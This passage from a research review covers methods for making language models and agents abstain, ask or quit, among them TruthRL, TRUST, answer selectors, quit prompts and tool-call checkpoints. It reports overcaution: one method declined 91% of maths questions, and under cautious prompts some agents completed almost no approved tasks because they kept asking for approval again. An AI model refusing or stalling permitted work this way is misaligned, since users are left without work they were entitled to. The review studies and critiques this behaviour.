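(The last figure is calculated from the network's overall accuracy, assuming equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.) Amplification reduced one kind of error but increased the other by about the same amount. The small network reduced both, so the circuit's activity contains information that the model does not fully use in its own decision.

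The network made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for both the unchanged models and a similar network that used randomly chosen components. An existing detector called HaMI, which uses a broader range of a model's internal activity, averaged 79%, so locating the circuit added only about two points. On question sets outside the network's training data, its advantage over the unchanged models fell to about seven points.

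The circuit is also less like a switch than the names of its parts suggest. When the researchers removed the parts that promote answering, more decisions changed from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%). These parts seem to help the model distinguish the two kinds of question, so disabling them would do harm.

The method worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, but it requires access to a model's internals, which users of most leading models do not have. It also addresses only questions that have no answer. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether it catches wrong answers to ordinary questions, so the table does not show how many correct answers a user would gain or lose.

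### Training with three outcomes

Changing how benchmarks are scored gives developers a reason to reduce guessing, but the model learns from the rewards it receives in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

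The middle value matters because the training method compares each response with the others in its group. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If both score −1, the model learns nothing from them. If "I don't know" gets the middle value instead, it scores higher than the wrong answer and becomes more likely. When the group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest, which makes the model less likely to decline questions it can answer.

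Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on one set of questions and tested them on four, with and without retrieved documents. As a control, they trained the same models with a reward that distinguished only between right answers and all other responses. Each cell gives the average share of right answers, followed by the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Before training | Two outcomes | Three outcomes | Errors avoided per right answer lost |
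|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% | 3.7 |
| Llama, without | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% | 7.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% | 3.4 |
| Qwen, without | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% | 5.8 |

The last column compares the two trained versions, which is a stricter test than a comparison with the untrained model. If the two-outcome models had declined at random, they would have avoided only 0.9 to 2.5 errors per right answer lost. The three-outcome models were therefore much better than chance at choosing which questions to decline, although they gave up 6 to 10 right answers per 100 questions.

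R-Tuning, an older method, can make models too cautious. It trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions that the model failed in all of 256 attempts. When given no documents, Qwen trained this way gave slightly fewer wrong answers than with TruthRL (11.3% compared with 12.9%) but only about half as many right ones (9.8% compared with 18.6%). On a set of school maths problems, a model trained with R-Tuning declined 91% of the questions, while one trained with TruthRL declined 3% and got 85% right.

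The reward for abstaining sets how cautious the model becomes. By the same arithmetic as for the AA-Omniscience index, a model that earns $r$ points for abstaining should answer only when its chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with three values of $r$ and tested it with documents on the questions it was trained for:

| Reward for abstaining | Should answer above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
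|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 avoided 7.5 errors per 100 questions and lost about one right answer. Raising it again avoided 3.6 more errors but lost six right answers, which is worthwhile only if an error does more damage than a right answer does good.

TruthRL gives every "I don't know" the same reward, whether or not it helps the user. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, reward useful ones more. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model partly on maths questions that lack essential information, such as one that asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. On these questions, the model gets 0.3 points for "I don't know", 1 point if it also identifies what is missing, and 0 for giving an answer. On solvable questions, it gets 1 point for a right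 answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for "I don't know".

The penalty of −1 discourages needless refusals, but it also makes a wild guess score better than "I don't know" on any solvable question. The model can therefore learn to spot a faulty question but not to decline a sound one that it lacks the ability or knowledge to answer. Liang and colleagues report that it performed about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions and still did well on answerable ones. One of their three tests used the same sources and procedure as some of the training examples, which probably favoured their model.

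### Rewarding the choice between acting and asking

An agent can do more than answer or decline. When2Call, a benchmark of single decisions, tests whether a model correctly chooses to answer directly, call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or say that the available tools cannot do the job. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen3 models to make this choice.

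In one study, rewarding only the correct choice made a model nearly as certain of its wrong decisions as of its right ones. The researchers measured certainty by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words of a response. The perplexities of right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5% before training and by 70.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent trained this way may choose better on average, but its certainty is less useful for deciding which choices to check.

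Their method, TRUST, makes the reward depend on the difference in perplexity between the wrong and the right decision:

$$m = \text{PPL}_{\text{wrong}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{right}}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/0.1}} .$$

A correct choice earns 3 points, a close one earns 2 (such as asking when the agent should have said it was unable), and any other earns 1. TRUST multiplies these points by $c$ and adds separate rewards for the content and format of the response. For example, if the wrong decision has a perplexity of 1.4 and the right one 1.2, $c$ is about 0.88 and a correct choice earns 2.6 points. If the perplexities are swapped, a correct choice earns only 0.4. After training with TRUST, the overlap was 35.3%, almost the same as before training.

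The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The last two columns come from ToolSandbox, which tests tool use in longer conversations and includes some tasks that lack necessary information.

| Training | Correct decisions, When2Call | Unsupported tool calls, When2Call | Direct answers where a tool was needed, When2Call | Overall score, ToolSandbox | Tasks with missing information, ToolSandbox |
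|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% | 52.9 | 90.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% | 39.4 | 96.0 |
| TRUST | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% | 56.4 | 94.4 |

Ordinary training produced the best score on tasks with missing information but lowered the overall ToolSandbox score by 13.5 points, because the agent became too reluctant to use its tools. TRUST kept most of the gain on those tasks and also raised the overall score, so it did more than make the agent more cautious.

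The small model's accuracy of 80.8% is level with Claude Sonnet 4's 80.5%, but the small model had trained on When2Call's training questions. On a third benchmark, BFCL-V4, TRUST raised the overall score from 38.6 to 48.0, but the score on multi-turn conversations fell slightly, from 52.0 to 49.6.

Zhou and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on whole conversations, applying the new reward at no more than two important turns in each. The model scored 68.3 on ToolSandbox, compared with 61.2 for a model trained on the conversations without that reward, and 90.7 instead of 55.6 on tasks with missing information. Of these training experiments, this one comes closest to a working agent, though the model is still far smaller than the leading ones.

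### Checking an answer before the user sees it

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and trains a second component, a selector, to decide whether to show the model's answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using Qwen3-14B on short factual questions without tools. The original model writes one answer, and the selector estimates the probability that it is correct. The user sees the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

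The researchers trained the selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, each labelled right or wrong. The table gives results per 100 TriviaQA questions, calculated from the published shares and averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, highest-scoring of four versions | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
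| Original model's own confidence, after calibration | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| Trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

The selector let through about 11 more right answers than a filter based on the model's own confidence, and no more wrong ones. Much of that gain came at the 85% threshold, where the confidence filter released answers to only two of 2,000 questions. At the 65% threshold, both systems answered about 40% of the questions, but 16% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23% of the confidence filter's.

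The reinforcement-learning results were inconclusive. Terven and colleagues tried larger comparison groups, more varied thresholds and a penalty that matched the stated threshold, but none of these changes produced a consistent gain across three repetitions. One difficulty is that the penalty for answering can cancel out. A right answer scores $1-\tau$ and a wrong one $-\tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. If every response in a group is an answer, subtracting the group's average removes $\tau$, and the model learns only that right answers are better than wrong ones. It learns about abstaining only from groups in which at least one response abstains. Llama already declined about 8% of one question set before TruthRL training, so it had some abstentions to learn from. But Qwen3-14B also declined some questions before training, so a lack of abstentions may not fully explain the weaker results.

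The selector did not transfer well to a second set of questions, NQ-Open. There, 43% of the answers it released were marked wrong, and it scored lower than a system that always declines. Some of those answers were correct but were marked wrong because the automatic marking accepted only listed wordings. Correcting a sample of the marks brought the score close to zero but not clearly above it. A selector trained on one kind of question may therefore need new labelled examples before anyone relies on it for another.

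Like belief-augmented generation, the selector adds a step after the model has drafted an answer. An agent working on a long task would need such a check before each important action, which Terven and colleagues did not test.

### Giving the agent permission to quit

Instructions require far fewer resources than training. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents that they could quit a task. The study tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. Every request was well meant but left out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and the agent could let in the wrong person.

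One version of the prompt only mentioned that the agent could quit. A stricter version required it to quit if it needed more information or could not rule out negative consequences. A judge model rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. On average, the simple version raised safety by 0.17 points, and the strict version raised it by 0.40 while lowering helpfulness by only 0.03.

That small average cost is misleading, because it includes models that hardly ever quit. Among the six proprietary models, the strict prompt raised safety by 0.64 and lowered helpfulness by about 0.10. The effects varied widely:

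| Model | Tasks quit | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 |

Claude Sonnet 4 quit almost three quarters of the tasks and was rated about as helpful as before. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. The low helpfulness ratings before the change support this, but the judge may also have rewarded agents for clearly explaining why they stopped.

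The study cannot show how often agents would quit ordinary tasks, because every request in it was risky and incomplete. An agent that followed the strict prompt literally would also not send most emails, since it can rarely rule out every negative consequence.

### A checkpoint before the tool call

Software around the agent can inspect a tool call before it takes effect. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, built a checkpoint that looks for three problems and responds differently to each:

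- If required information is missing or ambiguous, the agent asks the user for it. For example, "Give Sarah a $500 bonus" fails because the company employs two Sarahs and the user gave no reason for the payment.
- If the agent cannot confirm the state of a system, such as whether a server has restarted, the software checks a limited number of times. If it still cannot tell, a person takes over.
- If the action needs approval, a separate model reads the conversation and decides whether the user has explicitly given it. If not, the agent asks.

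The checkpoint can detect an empty field even when the agent is certain, whereas the quitting prompt depends on the agent recognizing its own doubt. To use the checkpoint, someone must first specify what each tool requires.

The researchers tested seven models on 120 requests where the agent should have stopped and 24 where the user had already approved the action. Each cell gives the number of hazardous requests blocked, followed by the number of approved tasks completed.

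| Model | No safeguard | Cautious prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 / 19 | 100 / 1 | 108 / 22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82 / 17 | 93 / 19 | 108 / 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 / 22 | 76 / 20 | 105 / 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83 / 6 | 91 / 1 | 109 / 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74 / 7 | 91 / 2 | 108 / 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 / 11 | 98 / 15 | 109 / 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 / 13 | 93 / 16 | 106 / 20 |

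The cautious prompt blocked more hazardous requests for every model, but GPT-4o and the two Claude models then completed almost none of the approved tasks, often because they asked for approval again. With the checkpoint, six of the seven models blocked more hazardous requests and completed more approved tasks than with no safeguard. The checkpoint still left two to six of the 24 approved tasks unfinished.

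The prompt used with the checkpoint also included an instruction not to ask again if the user had already confirmed, which makes it hard to attribute the largest gains to the checkpoint. That instruction alone might explain much of the rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6's completed tasks from 1 to 18. A fair comparison would add it to the cautious prompt as well. The sample is also small. The researchers wrote 24 original scenarios and paraphrased each five times, so the 24 approved tasks may represent only about four different situations.

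Whether the checkpoint is worthwhile also depends on how common hazardous requests are. It looks worthwhile in the test, where hazardous requests outnumbered approved ones by five to one. With the checkpoint, Llama blocked 44 more hazardous requests and completed four fewer approved tasks. In an office where only 50 of every 1,000 requests are hazardous, the checkpoint would, at the same rates, stop about 18 more hazardous actions and interrupt about 158 more legitimate tasks.

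Many of those interruptions would require only a short reply from the user, whereas a mistaken payment or a deleted database could be much harder to fix. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian therefore let the organization set the rules for each tool, so it can require approval for deleting a database but not for reading one.
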